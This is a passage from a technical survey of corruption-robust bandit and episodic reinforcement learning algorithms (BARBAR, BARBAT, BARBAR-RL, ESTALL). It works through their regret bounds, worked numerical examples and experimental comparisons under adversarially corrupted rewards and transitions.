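The hypothetical paths are a problem because the bonuses shrink only where the learner actually goes. If the schedule makes the learner follow such a path with probability at least 1/ρ, a visit on the hypothetical path is at most ρ times as likely as a real visit. The errors on a hypothetical path are therefore at most ρ times those on real paths. Summing over the H possible switching steps gives a total of at most ρ(1 + H) times the errors on the real path.

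For episodes that end in layer ℓ⋆ or a faster one, ρ is at most 4eCH log₂(2C). The algorithm switches to layer ℓ⋆ at a given step with probability of order 1/(CH), up to a logarithmic factor. It then stays there until the episode ends with probability at least 1/e, because it leaves at any one step with probability at most 1/H. With two actions, 30 steps and C = 100, ρ is at most about 250,000. A learner that chose actions uniformly at random would follow a given policy for all 30 steps in only about one in a billion episodes.

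### Where C and C² come from

The factor ρ produces the term C × min{√(SAT), G}. Without corruption, the bonuses of a UCBVI learner add up to order √(SAT), or to order G if the gaps are large enough. For episodes that end in layer ℓ⋆ or a faster one, the proof multiplies this sum by ρ, and therefore by C. As in the bandit race, C multiplies the regret because a sufficiently robust layer controls only about one in every C episodes.

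The C² term arises because C appears twice in the same product. Layer ℓ⋆'s bonus for the common data contains 2^ℓ⋆ H² / n, where 2^ℓ⋆ is at most 2C. Summing this over the visits to all SA pairs gives order SAC, as for UCBVI with known corruption, and multiplying by ρ gives SAC². Each pair also needs a number of visits proportional to C before its count can be used in the proof, because up to CH of the recorded visits may come from corrupted episodes. These early visits contribute another term of order SAC². The S²AC term comes from the error in the estimated transition probabilities.

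Episodes that end in a layer more robust than ℓ⋆ add less to the regret bound. For these episodes, the proof uses that layer's own data, whose bonus allows for only a logarithmic number of corrupted episodes. The relevant ρ is at most 4eHℓ, a bound that does not depend on C, because the episodes have already reached that layer and only the step at which they reached it still matters.

The bound in terms of G uses the same argument as the analysis of UCBVI without corruption. Uncertainty well below an action's gap cannot lead a layer to choose that action, so the proof sets errors this small to zero, a technique known as clipping.

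For example, the sum of the first n terms of 1/√1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … grows without limit, roughly as 2√n. If the gap is 0.1 and the sum includes only terms of at least 0.1, it stops after 100 terms at about 19. In general, a clipped sum is of order 1/gap however long the run lasts. Optimal actions have a gap of zero, so the proof clips their errors at a threshold proportional to the smallest positive gap. This is why G has a separate term for these actions.

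### Corrupted transitions and computation

Because C counts corrupted episodes, the guarantee covers any change to the rewards, the transition probabilities or both. Lykouris and colleagues describe it as the first sublinear regret guarantee for episodic reinforcement learning in which transitions can deviate at all from independent draws and the learner sees only the outcomes of its own actions. They note that, because of the C² term, the bound is sublinear only if C grows more slowly than √T, even when the gaps are large.

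Planning remains efficient because the algorithm never lists policies. Each episode requires one backward pass for each of the roughly log₂(HT) layers. A pass takes about four times as many operations as in UCBVI because it computes an upper and a lower bound from two sets of estimates. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a million episodes, there are 24 layers, and each pass takes about 8,000 operations, or roughly 190,000 per episode. The algorithm also stores separate transition counts for each layer, so it needs about log₂(HT) times as much memory as UCBVI.

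## Sampling arms by estimated gap without eliminating them

In the race between parallel layers, a layer that has wrongly dropped the best arm must wait for a slower layer to correct it, which multiplies C by K/Δ(a) in the regret bound. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), avoids this wait by never dropping an arm. It plays every arm at least a few times in each stretch of the run, so an arm that looked bad only because of false rewards can recover. Its regret bound adds KC to the usual regret, with no division by the gap.

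### One epoch of BARBAR

The learner needs the number of rounds T and a permitted failure probability δ. It sets λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂T / δ) and divides the run into epochs. Epoch m has five steps:

1. For each arm a, the learner plans n(a) = λ / g(a)² plays, where g(a) is the gap it estimated in the previous epoch. In epoch 1, every g(a) is 1.
2. It adds up the planned plays to get the length of the epoch, N_m.
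3. In each of the N_m rounds, it draws an arm at random, choosing arm a with probability n(a)/N_m.
4. At the end, it divides the total reward from each arm by n(a) to get an average r(a). It then finds r⋆, the largest value of r(a) − g(a)/16 over all arms.
5. The new estimated gap of arm a is r⋆ − r(a), or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

The number of plays in step 1 has the same form as in elimination. The margin g(a)/16 in step 4 is the random error of an average over λ/g(a)² plays. Subtracting it makes r⋆ unlikely to exceed the true best mean by chance. The minimum of 2^(−m) in step 5 limits each arm to λ4^m plays in the next epoch. The estimated gap of the arm that determines r⋆ always equals this minimum, so epoch m lasts at least λ4^(m−1) rounds, and a run of T rounds has at most log₂T epochs.

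The averages use only the current epoch's rewards, so corrupted rewards from earlier epochs cannot affect them directly. Discarding the old data usually loses little information, because each epoch tends to be about four times as long as the one before.

### A corrupted epoch followed by a clean one

Suppose three arms always give rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively, and the learner plays each arm exactly as often as planned. Let λ be 100 to keep the numbers small, although the formula gives about 11,000 for a million rounds and δ = 0.01.

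Throughout epoch 1, the adversary lowers arm 1's reward to 0 and raises arm 3's to 1. Each change is 0.9, so the adversary uses 270 units of corruption over the 300 rounds, then stops.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Plays in epoch 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average in epoch 1, corrupted | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimated gap after epoch 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
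| Plays in epoch 2 | 114 | 400 | 400 |
| Average in epoch 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Estimated gap after epoch 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Plays in epoch 3 | 1,600 | 858 | 182 |

After epoch 1, r⋆ is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375, which is also the estimated gap of arm 1. Arm 1, the best arm, therefore gets the fewest plays in epoch 2. But its 114 plays are enough to reveal its true mean, and in epoch 3 it gets more plays than the other two arms together. If the learner had dropped arm 1 after epoch 1, it would have lost at least 0.4 in every later round.

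The attack adds about 173 to the regret of epoch 2 and about 60 to that of epoch 3. Epoch 3 is still affected because arm 1 was played only a few times in epoch 2, which gave it a wide margin of 0.94/16. This made r⋆ slightly too low and the estimated gaps of arms 2 and 3 too small.

### Why the order of play must be unpredictable

Let C_m be the largest total change that the adversary makes to any single arm's rewards during epoch m. Gupta and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every average in every epoch satisfies

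|r(a) − μ(a)| ≤ 2C_m/N_m + g(a)/16,

and the learner never plays an arm more than twice as often as planned.

The corruption term has N_m in the denominator, rather than the much smaller n(a), because the learner draws arms at random. As with sub-sampling in the race, the learner sees on average at most C_m × n(a)/N_m of the corruption to arm a. Dividing by n(a) gives an average error of at most C_m/N_m, however rarely the learner plays the arm. The factor 2 and part of the margin g(a)/16 allow for draws that hit more corrupted rounds than average.

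This step requires a weak adversary, one that fixes c before the learner draws an arm. Let Y be 1 if the learner draws arm a in a round and 0 otherwise, and let q = n(a)/N_m. The proof treats the terms (Y − q) × c as martingale differences, so each must average zero given the history before the draw. An adversary that sees or can predict the draw can set c to zero whenever Y is 0. The terms then all have the same sign and no longer cancel, so the error can reach C_m/n(a).

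In the example, arm 1 gets 114 of the 914 rounds in epoch 2. A weak adversary would need about 822 units of corruption to reduce the arm's average to 0 again, since it would have to falsify the arm's reward in every round. A strong adversary would need only about 102. The arms that look worst get the fewest plays, so a strong adversary needs the least corruption to keep their averages low.

### From estimation errors to regret

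Although the averages come from a single epoch, the estimated gaps still depend on earlier corruption. A false gap from the previous epoch changes the number of plays in this one, and through it the size of the random errors. Only about an eighth of the effect carries over each time. The proof therefore uses a discounted sum of past corruption,

ρ = 2 × [C_m/N_m + C_(m−1)/(8N_(m−1)) + C_(m−2)/(64N_(m−2)) + …].

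At the end of epoch m, the estimated gap of arm a lies between Δ(a)/2 − 3ρ − (3/4) × 2^(−m) and 2 × (Δ(a) + 2^(−m) + ρ). Without corruption, the estimate is therefore correct up to a constant factor once 2^(−m) is well below Δ(a).

To bound the regret, take one wrong arm a in epoch m, and let ρ be the discounted sum at the end of the previous epoch. There are three cases:

- If Δ(a) ≤ 4/2^m, the epoch is too early to measure the gap. The arm gets at most λ4^(m−1) plays, which is no more than 4λ/Δ(a)², so it adds at most 4λ/Δ(a) to the regret.
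- If the gap is larger than that and ρ is below Δ(a)/32, the estimated gap is at least Δ(a)/32. The arm then gets at most 1,024λ/Δ(a)² plays and adds at most 1,024λ/Δ(a).
- If ρ is at least Δ(a)/32, the estimated gap may be far too small, and only the limit of λ4^(m−1) plays remains. Since Δ(a) is at most 32ρ, the arm adds at most 32ρ × λ4^(m−1).

The first two cases can occur in each of the log₂T epochs, so they contribute order λ log T / Δ(a) in total per arm. The third case produces the corruption term. Suppose the adversary introduces corruption C_s in epoch s. That epoch lasts at least λ4^(s−1) rounds, so the corruption adds at most 2C_s/(λ4^(s−1)) to ρ. In epoch s + 1, the algorithm can play the arm up to λ4^s times, and the regret from this corruption is at most 32 × 2 × 4 × C_s = 256C_s. One epoch later, the limit on plays is four times higher but the discount has reduced the effect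 on ρ to an eighth, so the regret is half as large. It halves again in each later epoch, so the total is at most 512C_s for each wrong arm.

Adding up the arms and epochs, and doubling everything because the actual plays may exceed the plan, gives the theorem of Gupta and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

KC + Σ (log T / Δ(a)) × log(K log T / δ).

Setting δ to 1/T gives expected regret of order KC + Σ log²(KT) / Δ(a). If the corruption is random, C in this bound means its expected value.

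The corruption term does not depend on the gap because, as in the lower bound for ten arms, a smaller gap takes less corruption to hide but also reduces the regret from each mistake.

BARBAR's worst-case regret over all gaps is of order √(KT) + KC, up to logarithmic factors. Corruption up to √(T/K) therefore does not increase the order of this bound. A learner that assumes this much corruption in advance has the same tolerance, but BARBAR's regret stays close to logarithmic when the gaps are large.

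### How an adversary lengthens the next epoch

Gupta and colleagues show with an example that BARBAR can lose KC. One arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other K − 1 arms always give 0. Without corruption, BARBAR estimates the gaps of the wrong arms as nearly 1 and plays each of them about λ times per epoch. The best arm gets λ4^(m−1) plays in epoch m, and these soon make up almost the whole epoch.

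Suppose there are ten arms and the adversary reduces the best arm's reward to 0 in every round of epoch 5. The learner plays the best arm about 256λ times in this epoch and the other arms about 9λ times in total, so the total corruption C is about 265λ. All averages are then 0, and all estimated gaps fall to the minimum of 2^(−5). In epoch 6, the learner therefore plays each arm about 1,024λ times. The nine suboptimal arms get about 9,216λ plays, each with a regret of 1, so the epoch's regret is about 35C. Without the attack, it would have been about 9λ.

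The adversary gains so much because it controls the length of the next epoch. Epoch 6 would have lasted about 1,033λ rounds, but the attack extends it to 10,240λ. For K arms, an attack of size C on a late enough epoch makes the next epoch last about 4KC rounds, and all but 4C of those rounds go to wrong arms.

A weak adversary forces regret of only order C, and Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner could achieve this without further knowledge. They removed the factor K in several special cases. If the learner knows C, it can run elimination in random order and lengthen each epoch to at least order C by playing the apparent best arm in the extra rounds. The error C/N_m then stays small even if all the corruption falls in one epoch. This gives regret of order C + Σ 1/Δ(a), ignoring logarithms.

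A learner that knows the smallest gap Δ can play the previous winner 4^m times in epoch m and every other arm λ/Δ² times. Corruption can then make it choose the wrong winner but cannot increase the plays of all the other arms at once. A learner that knows the best mean μ⋆ can use it in place of r⋆ and keep each estimated gap from shrinking by more than half between consecutive epochs. If all corruption comes at the start of the run, restarting ordinary elimination whenever the number of rounds doubles is enough.

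### Fixed epoch lengths in BARBAT

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed the factor K without such knowledge. Their algorithm, BARBAT ("Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust"), changes BARBAR in three ways.

First, epoch m always lasts Kλ_m × 4^(m−1) rounds, where λ_m replaces λ and depends only on K and m. This is the maximum length, which the epoch would have if every estimated gap were at its minimum. Whatever the adversary does, each epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before.

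Second, the learner plans λ_m / g(a)² plays for every arm except the one with the highest average in the previous epoch. That arm gets all the remaining rounds. The learner still draws the arms at random, so the argument about the error 2C_m/N_m applies.

Third, BARBAT lowers the permitted failure probability from epoch to epoch. Because one arm gets all the spare rounds, the learner could spend nearly the whole epoch on a wrong arm if chance errors make it look best. BARBAT therefore sets the failure probability δ_m of epoch m to at most 1/N_m, so such failures add at most about one unit of regret per epoch on average. It then sets λ_m = 256 ln(4K/δ_m). Neither formula involves T, so the learner doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance.

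BARBAR divides each arm's total reward by its planned number of plays, so an arm that happens to be played more than planned can have an average above 1. BARBAT makes a small correction by capping the averages at 1.

The attack on epoch 5 is now much less effective. If λ_m is treated as constant, epoch 5 lasts 2,560λ rounds instead of 265λ, so reducing the best arm's reward to 0 throughout uses C = 2,560λ. Epoch 6 lasts 10,240λ rounds, with 1,024λ plays for each arm, and the regret is again 9,216λ, which is 3.6C, compared with 35C for BARBAR. The adversary could instead make one wrong arm look best, so that the learner plays it for almost all of epoch 6, but the regret would still be only about 4C.

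BARBAT's proof uses the same three cases as BARBAR's. When corruption is large relative to the gaps, each affected arm loses at most 64ρ per play. BARBAR's proof had to bound each arm's plays separately by λ4^(m−1) and compare them with a previous epoch that could be K times shorter. In BARBAT, all arms share an epoch of known length N_m, so the total loss across arms is at most 128ρN_m. Since N_m is at most 14/3 times the previous epoch's length, the sum of these losses over all epochs is of order C.

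The expected regret of BARBAT is at most of order

C + Σ log T × log(KT) / Δ(a) + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ) / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest positive gap. The first term matches the regret that no learner can avoid. The second still has two logarithms of T, one from the number of epochs and one from λ_m, while UCB on uncorrupted data has only one.

The third term is the regret from relying on the apparent best arm. In the first log₂(8/Δ) epochs, there may not be enough data to distinguish the best arm from a close competitor. If the competitor gets the spare rounds, it can add regret of order Kλ_m/Δ per epoch. After those epochs, only corruption or, rarely, chance can make a suboptimal arm look best, so the term does not grow with T.

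Ghaffari et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, also removed the factor K. Hu and Chen give the resulting bound as C + K log²T / Δ, and attribute the difference from their own bound to the use of one failure probability for all epochs. The two bounds are similar when all gaps are equal. But if one of nine wrong arms has gap 0.01 and the others have gap 0.5, K/Δ is 1,000, while the sum of 1/Δ(a) is 116. Over a million rounds, the terms without C are then about 191,000 for Ghaffari et al. and 58,000 for BARBAT, ignoring constants.

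Hu and Chen also adapted BARBAT to learners that see rewards only at the end of each of a few batches (BB-BARBAT) and to groups of agents that pool their data (MA-BARBAT).

### The bounds for ten arms

The figures below give the order of each bound on expected regret in the ten-arm example with a million rounds. They omit constants, and the corruption term of the race also omits a logarithm.

| Algorithm | Corruption term | C = 10 | C = 1,000 | Other terms |
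|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between layers | K·C·Σ 1/Δ(a) | 9,000 | 900,000 | 20,000 |
| BARBAR | KC | 100 | 10,000 | 23,400 |
| BARBAT | C | 10 | 1,000 | 21,100 |

For C = 1,000, BARBAT reduces the corruption term from 10,000 to 1,000, but the whole bound only falls from about 33,400 to 22,100, because the squared-logarithm terms make up most of it. BARBAT's advantage grows with K and C.

The omitted constants are very large. The calculation above gives a corruption term of about 1,000C per wrong arm for BARBAR, and the proof for BARBAT gives 2,880C in total. Since regret cannot exceed 100,000 in this example, neither proof gives a useful bound when C = 1,000.

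The algorithms' large constants also make their early epochs long. With δ = 0.01, BARBAR's λ is about 12,300, so its first epoch takes 123,000 rounds and its second takes 491,000. Without corruption, all ten arms have the same estimated gap as long as the minimum estimated gap is above 0.1, so the learner plays them equally often. This continues through the first four epochs, which take about 10 million rounds for BARBAR and 4.2 million for BARBAT. Over a million rounds, both algorithms would therefore have a regret of 90,000, the same as choosing arms at random. A practical version needs a much smaller λ, for which the proofs no longer hold as written.

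### Running times and experiments

BARBAR changes its probabilities only between epochs, so each round requires little more than one random draw. Algorithms based on follow the regularized leader (FTRL) compute a new distribution over the arms in every round, usually by solving an optimization problem numerically.

*Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2021) compared CBARBAR with Tsallis-INF, an FTRL method, over 10 million rounds. CBARBAR is a version of BARBAR for choosing several arms at once, but the paper restricted it to one arm per round. The figures are average regrets over 512 runs.

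| Arms and gap | Algorithm | Time | C = 0 | C = 6,000 | C = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, gap 0.1 | Tsallis-INF | 6.3 s | 395 | 12,974 | 62,167 |
| 10 arms, gap 0.1 | CBARBAR | 2.2 s | 6,967 | 16,851 | 60,262 |
| 100 arms, gap 0.3 | Tsallis-INF | 41.3 s | 1,702 | 16,604 | 65,771 |
| 100 arms, gap 0.3 | CBARBAR | 2.2 s | 30,650 | 42,116 | 96,005 |

CBARBAR takes the same time for 100 arms as for 10, while Tsallis-INF takes more than six times as long for 100. CBARBAR's total running time is of order T log K + K log T, compared with TK times the number of numerical iterations per round for Tsallis-INF. But on uncorrupted data, CBARBAR has about 18 times the regret of Tsallis-INF.

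With heavy corruption, the difference is small for ten arms. Between C = 0 and C = 30,000, CBARBAR's regret rises by about 1.8 per unit of corruption with ten arms and 2.2 with a hundred. If the regret were of order KC, the second figure would be much larger, so this corruption did not exploit the weakness in the epoch lengths. The low regret at C = 0 also suggests that the implementation used a far smaller constant than BARBAR's λ, because with λ the algorithm would have sampled the ten arms almost equally for the entire run.

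The published version of the BARBAT paper, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), adds experiments on related problems. Each run had 12 or 16 arms, 50,000 rounds and a corruption level of 2,000 or 5,000, and Hu and Chen averaged the results over 50 runs.

The first experiment compared MA-BARBAT, run with ten agents, against an earlier algorithm called DRAA and versions of BARBAR and FTRL in which each agent learned alone. MA-BARBAT had the lowest regret per agent in all four settings, and its regret rose least when C increased from 2,000 to 5,000. Its lead over BARBAR and FTRL is partly due to shared data, since each agent using those methods had only a tenth as many observations. DRAA's agents also cooperate, so the comparison with DRAA is a better test of the algorithm itself.

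The second experiment used problems in which playing one arm also reveals the rewards of some others. On two such networks of arms, a version of BARBAT had lower regret than two FTRL methods, one with a Shannon-entropy penalty and one with a Tsallis-entropy penalty. In the third experiment, the learner chose three of 12 arms or four of 16 in each round, and BARBAT had lower regret than four FTRL-type algorithms. Hu and Chen expect BARBAT to save the most computation when the learner chooses several arms at once, because the optimization problem FTRL solves in each round becomes harder.

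BARBAT had lower regret than the FTRL methods in these experiments, whereas the FTRL method had lower regret in five of six cases in the 2021 comparison. However, the two comparisons used different problems, and 50,000 rounds is a short run. FTRL methods have a better regret guarantee for the standard bandit, with log T where BARBAT has log²T, so these experiments do not show that BARBAT would have lower regret in long runs with a single learner.

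## Treating policies as arms in tabular Markov decision processes

BARBAR recovers from false rewards because it never drops an arm. Chen and colleagues applied this idea to Markov decision processes by treating each deterministic policy as an arm, with the total reward of an episode as the arm's reward. The regret of their algorithm, BARBAR-RL, is the usual regret plus a corruption term, whereas SUPERVISED.C multiplies the usual regret by C. But BARBAR-RL needs far more computation.

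BARBAR is impractical when every policy is treated as an arm, because it plays every arm in every epoch and its regret includes a term of K times C. A process with 5 states, 2 actions and 5 steps has 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 policies, so after a million episodes the learner would have tried fewer than one in thirty. Chen and colleagues note in their conference slides that the regret of this naive version depends on the number of policies, A^(HS).

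Unlike pulling an arm, following a policy for one episode reveals rewards and transitions that many other policies would also encounter. BARBAR-RL therefore sorts the policies into a few groups by estimated gap and evaluates all the policies in a group from shared data.

### Simulated episodes

A sub-algorithm called ESTALL evaluates the policies. It keeps a list of the rewards and next states observed for each state-action pair. To simulate an episode of a policy, it starts in the first state, looks up the policy's action, and takes the first unused observation from the list for that pair. This observation gives a reward and a next state, and the simulation continues from that state. If the list has no unused observations left, the simulated episode fails.

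The method comes from *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to find a good policy in a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of H, if total rewards are at most 1. Without corruption, each stored observation is a random draw from the correct distribution, and a simulation uses it only once, so the simulated episode has the same distribution as a real one. A simulation can also use an observation from step 1 at step 4, because the true transition probabilities are the same at every step.

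ESTALL simulates F episodes for each policy, where F depends on the required precision ε. It can reuse all observations for each new policy. If too many simulations fail at any one state-action pair, the learner follows the policy for 6F real episodes and adds the data to the lists.

The two-step machine from earlier has 16 policies. Starting with empty lists, ESTALL might proceed as follows:

| Policy | Missing observations | Source of its episodes |
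|---|---|---|
| Always run | running a worn machine | 6F real episodes |
| Run, then repair | repairing a worn machine | 6F real episodes |
| Repair, then run | running a sound machine | 6F real episodes |
| Repair, then run if sound and repair if worn | none | simulation |
| Repair, then repair if sound and run if worn | repairing a sound machine | 6F real episodes |
| The other 11 policies | none | simulation |

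The learner follows only four policies, but this saves no episodes in such a small process. It takes 24F episodes, while following all 16 policies for F episodes each would take 16F. The approach saves episodes when there are many more policies than state-action pairs.

### Why the sample size grows with the logarithm

The limit on how many policies ESTALL actually follows does not depend on the length of the list. If the learner has already followed a policy that visits some pair v times per episode on average, the 6F real episodes contain about 6Fv observations of the pair, and almost certainly at least 3Fv. A new policy that visits the pair less than 2v times per episode needs at most about 2Fv observations for its F simulations, and almost certainly fewer than 3Fv, so the stored data is enough.

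So each time a shortage at this pair makes the learner follow a new policy, that policy visits the pair at least twice as often as any earlier one. No policy can visit a pair more than H times per episode, and ESTALL allows shortages at pairs with fewer than ε/(SAH) expected visits. The expected visits to each pair can therefore double at most log₂(H²SA/ε) times. With 5 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, the learner follows at most 113 of the 34 million policies.

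The number of policies does affect F, because all the estimates must be accurate at the same time. For a single policy, the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially in F, so F only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of policies to keep the total chance of failure below δ. Chen and colleagues require

F = 8S²A²H⁴ log(2M/δ) / ε²,

where M is the number of policies in the group. A failed simulation counts as a total reward of 0, and the limits on failures ensure that this shifts no estimate by more than 6ε.

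The original method needed on the order of 1/ε³ episodes because it split the data into separate sets and used each set for only one simulated episode per policy. ESTALL pools all the data and counts failures for each pair, which reduces the number of episodes to order 1/ε².

The constants are still large. For the five-step process with 34 million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ESTALL needs up to 770 billion episodes according to the formulas, compared with 950 billion for following every policy separately for as long as a standard bound requires. But increasing the number of steps to seven multiplies the figure for ESTALL by about 5 and the figure for separate evaluation by about 2,600.

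### A smaller list for long episodes

The logarithm of A^(HS) is HS log A, which still grows with the length of the episode. BARBAR-RL limits this growth with a net of policies, another idea from Wang and colleagues. The net contains one optimal policy for each Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are multiples of some small number. At least one of these processes is very close to the true one, so its optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true process.

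With a spacing suited to T episodes, the net has at most (HT + 1)^(S²A + SA) policies. Restricting the learner to the net adds at most 8H²S to the regret over the whole run. The net is useful only for long episodes. With 5 states, 2 actions and a million episodes, the bound on its size falls below the full list's A^(HS) policies only when episodes have at least about 340 steps, where both numbers are around 10⁵¹². For shorter episodes, the learner uses the full list.

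### One epoch of BARBAR-RL

Epoch m has five steps:

1. The learner sorts the policies into groups. Group j contains those with an estimated gap of about 2^(−j). In the first epoch, all policies are in one group.
2. It starts a separate copy of ESTALL for each group, with a precision of 2^(−j)/128, and plans n(j) episodes for it. This number grows as 4^j, and the sum over all groups is the length of the epoch, N_m.
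3. Before each episode, it draws a group at random, with probability n(j)/N_m for group j. The group's copy then follows whichever policy it needs data for. If the copy has already finished, it follows any policy in the group.
4. If some copy has not finished after N_m episodes, the learner discards the data and repeats the epoch with the same groups. Each attempt is a sub-epoch.
5. Otherwise it computes new gaps by BARBAR's rule, rounded to powers of two, and moves to the next epoch.

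If the estimates for the machine were accurate, the eight policies with gaps of 0.6 to 0.8 would form one group, the four with gap 0.4 a second, and the two with gap 0.05 a third. The two optimal policies, which differ only in a situation that never arises, would form the last. The number of groups never exceeds about log T, regardless of the number of policies.

A copy may follow only policies from its own group. The group with the smallest estimated gaps gets the most episodes, so collecting its data with a bad policy would add a lot of regret.

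As in BARBAR, the random draw protects small groups from a weak adversary.

### How a late finish reveals corrupted transitions

Corruption can harm ESTALL in two ways. False observations can distort its estimates, and false transitions can also prevent it from finishing on time.

Let C_R and C_P be the corruption in the episodes that one copy uses. Each false observation enters at most one simulated episode per policy. A false reward changes that episode's total by the amount of the corruption, while a false transition can change all the later rewards, which add up to at most H. Every estimate is therefore within

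7ε + (H·C_P + C_R)/F

of the policy's true value, with probability at least 1 − δ.

False transitions also invalidate the doubling argument. They can keep real episodes away from states that a policy normally visits, or send simulated episodes to states with little data. The learner may then have to follow many more policies than planned. Chen and colleagues prove that this is unlikely if C_P is at most εF/(2SAH²). If a copy overruns, the learner can therefore conclude that C_P exceeded that bound.

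False rewards cannot cause an overrun. A deterministic policy's action depends only on the state and the step, so the rewards do not affect which observations a simulation uses.

Since F is of order 1/ε², the threshold for C_P is of order 1/ε, which is about the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring S, A and H. An adversary therefore needs a C_P of about 100 to spoil an epoch of 10,000 episodes.

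### The regret bound

Let Δ be the policy gap, and let β stand for S²A^(3/2)H² × min{√H, √(SA)}. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret against a weak adversary is at most of order

β × min{√T, 1/Δ} + S²A²H²·C_P + SA·C_R + C_P²/H + C_P·C_R/H²,

leaving out logarithms. Without the factors of S, A and H, this is min{√T, 1/Δ} + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_R). The algorithm needs T, but not C_P, C_R or Δ.

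With T = 1,000,000, a very small Δ and the factors of S, A and H left out, the bound takes these values:

| C_P | C_R | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 12,110 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 112,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,003,000 |

If the adversary changes only rewards, and does so in 100 episodes of five steps each, C_R is at most 500 and the bound is at most 1,500. The bound for SUPERVISED.C, C√T + C², would be 110,000.

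However, the omitted factors are large. With 5 states, 2 actions, 5 steps per episode and a million episodes, β is about 4,000 and the first term alone is about 4 million, while the regret cannot exceed 5 million. For UCBVI on uncorrupted data, the corresponding figure, H√(SAT), is about 16,000. With the constants from the pseudocode, the first epoch would last more than 10¹⁷ episodes.

### Without corrupted transitions

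If C_P is 0, then with high probability no copy overruns, so the learner never repeats an epoch. The rest of the proof follows BARBAR's, with groups in place of arms.

The algorithm plans β²4^j episodes for group j, up to logarithmic factors. Let ρ be a discounted sum of the average corruption in past epochs. The true gap of any policy in the group is at most the larger of 64 × 2^(−j) and 64ρ.

If the first limit applies, the group's regret in the epoch is at most 64 × 2^(−j) × β²4^j = 64β²2^j. This is 64β times the square root of the group's planned number of episodes, so the sum over groups and epochs is of order β√T. Alternatively, 2^j is at most 64 divided by the largest true gap in the group, so the regret is of order β²/Δ. The published theorem has β/Δ because one line of the proof uses β where the definition of the planned number gives β². This does not change the dependence on T,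 Δ or C.

Suppose the second limit applies and the adversary uses C_R units of corruption in epoch s. This corruption adds about SA·C_R/N_s to ρ. Epoch s + 1 is up to about four times as long as the minimum for epoch s, so its regret from the corruption is of order SA·C_R. As in BARBAR's proof, this regret shrinks from epoch to epoch, here to a quarter each time, so the total is also of order SA·C_R.

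The factor SA replaces K in BARBAR's term KC. It arises because the learner needs about SA times F real episodes to simulate F episodes for each policy, and it is exposed to corruption in all of the real episodes.

### Where the product with C_P arises

When the adversary corrupts transitions, the learner may have to repeat epochs, which causes two further kinds of regret.

The first is the ordinary regret of a discarded sub-epoch, which is of order β√N_m. An overrun requires C_P of order √N_m, so this regret is proportional to the corruption used. Summing it over the discarded sub-epochs gives the term S²A²H²·C_P.

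The second comes from earlier corruption. Each repeat uses the same groups, because the learner has no new estimates. If an earlier epoch put bad policies in the group with the smallest gaps, the learner follows them again in every repeat. Each repeat can add regret of up to about SA(H·C_P + C_R), and there are at most about C_P/(H²SA) repeats. Multiplying these bounds gives C_P²/H + C_P·C_R/H².

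For example, if we again ignore S, A and H, an adversary that uses 1,000 units on false rewards in one epoch makes the learner lose about 1,000 in reward in the next. If the adversary also forces ten repeats with false transitions, the learner loses about 1,000 more in each repeat.

The product overstates the damage in late epochs because the proof replaces a factor of 2^(−m) with 1. Before that step, the proof shows that epoch m repeats at most about 2^(−m)·C_P/(H²SA) times, since forcing a repeat takes more corruption in a longer epoch.

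### Policy gaps and action gaps

Chen and colleagues call 1/Δ the policy gap complexity. To compare it with the gap complexity G, they reduce G to 1/gap_min, where gap_min is the smallest positive action gap. If p is the probability that the best policy reaches a state where it first differs from the second-best policy, then 1/Δ is at most 1/(p × gap_min). For the two-step machine, gap_min is 0.2 and the policies differ only after a failed repair, so p is 1/4. The bound is therefore 20, which equals 1/Δ. The two measures are close if the best and second-best policies differ in the first state or in states that the learner often reaches.

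The two gaps can also differ greatly in size. Suppose each episode with the machine has 11 steps. The best policy repairs the machine until it is sound and then runs it, except that at the last step it runs the machine even if it is worn. The second-best policy differs only in repairing a worn machine at the last step, which matters only after ten failed repairs in a row. That happens about once in a million episodes. The smallest action gap is 0.2, so 1/gap_min is 5, but 1/Δ is about 5.2 million. Over a million episodes, √T is only 1,000, so the gap-dependent part of the bound does not improve on it.

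Wei and colleagues state that G is at most 1/Δ, ignoring factors of S, A and H. When these factors are included, G can exceed 1/Δ. For the two-step machine, G is 62.

### Policy elimination under a strong adversary

Drawing groups at random does not help against a strong adversary. For this case, Chen and colleagues give a second algorithm, BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL, which drops policies permanently but allows for a large amount of corruption.

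It keeps one set of active policies instead of several groups. In each epoch it runs a single copy of ESTALL on the whole set and repeats the epoch if the copy does not finish. It then drops every policy whose estimate is below the highest one by more than about

√T/N_m + 2^(−m)/8,

leaving out factors of S, A and H in the first term. This term protects the best policy as long as the total corruption is at most of order √T. With more corruption, the regret bound holds trivially, as it does for bandits.

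The regret is at most of order

β√T + C_R²/(SAH³) + SAH·C_P²,

or √T + (C_P + C_R)² without the factors of S, A and H. The first term arises because a policy that remains active can have a gap of about √T/N_m, which costs up to √T over the N_m episodes of an epoch. This happens even on uncorrupted data, so the bound has no version with 1/Δ. The C_P² term comes from repeats. An epoch that overruns has at most about C_P² episodes, and the learner may lose the whole reward in each of them.

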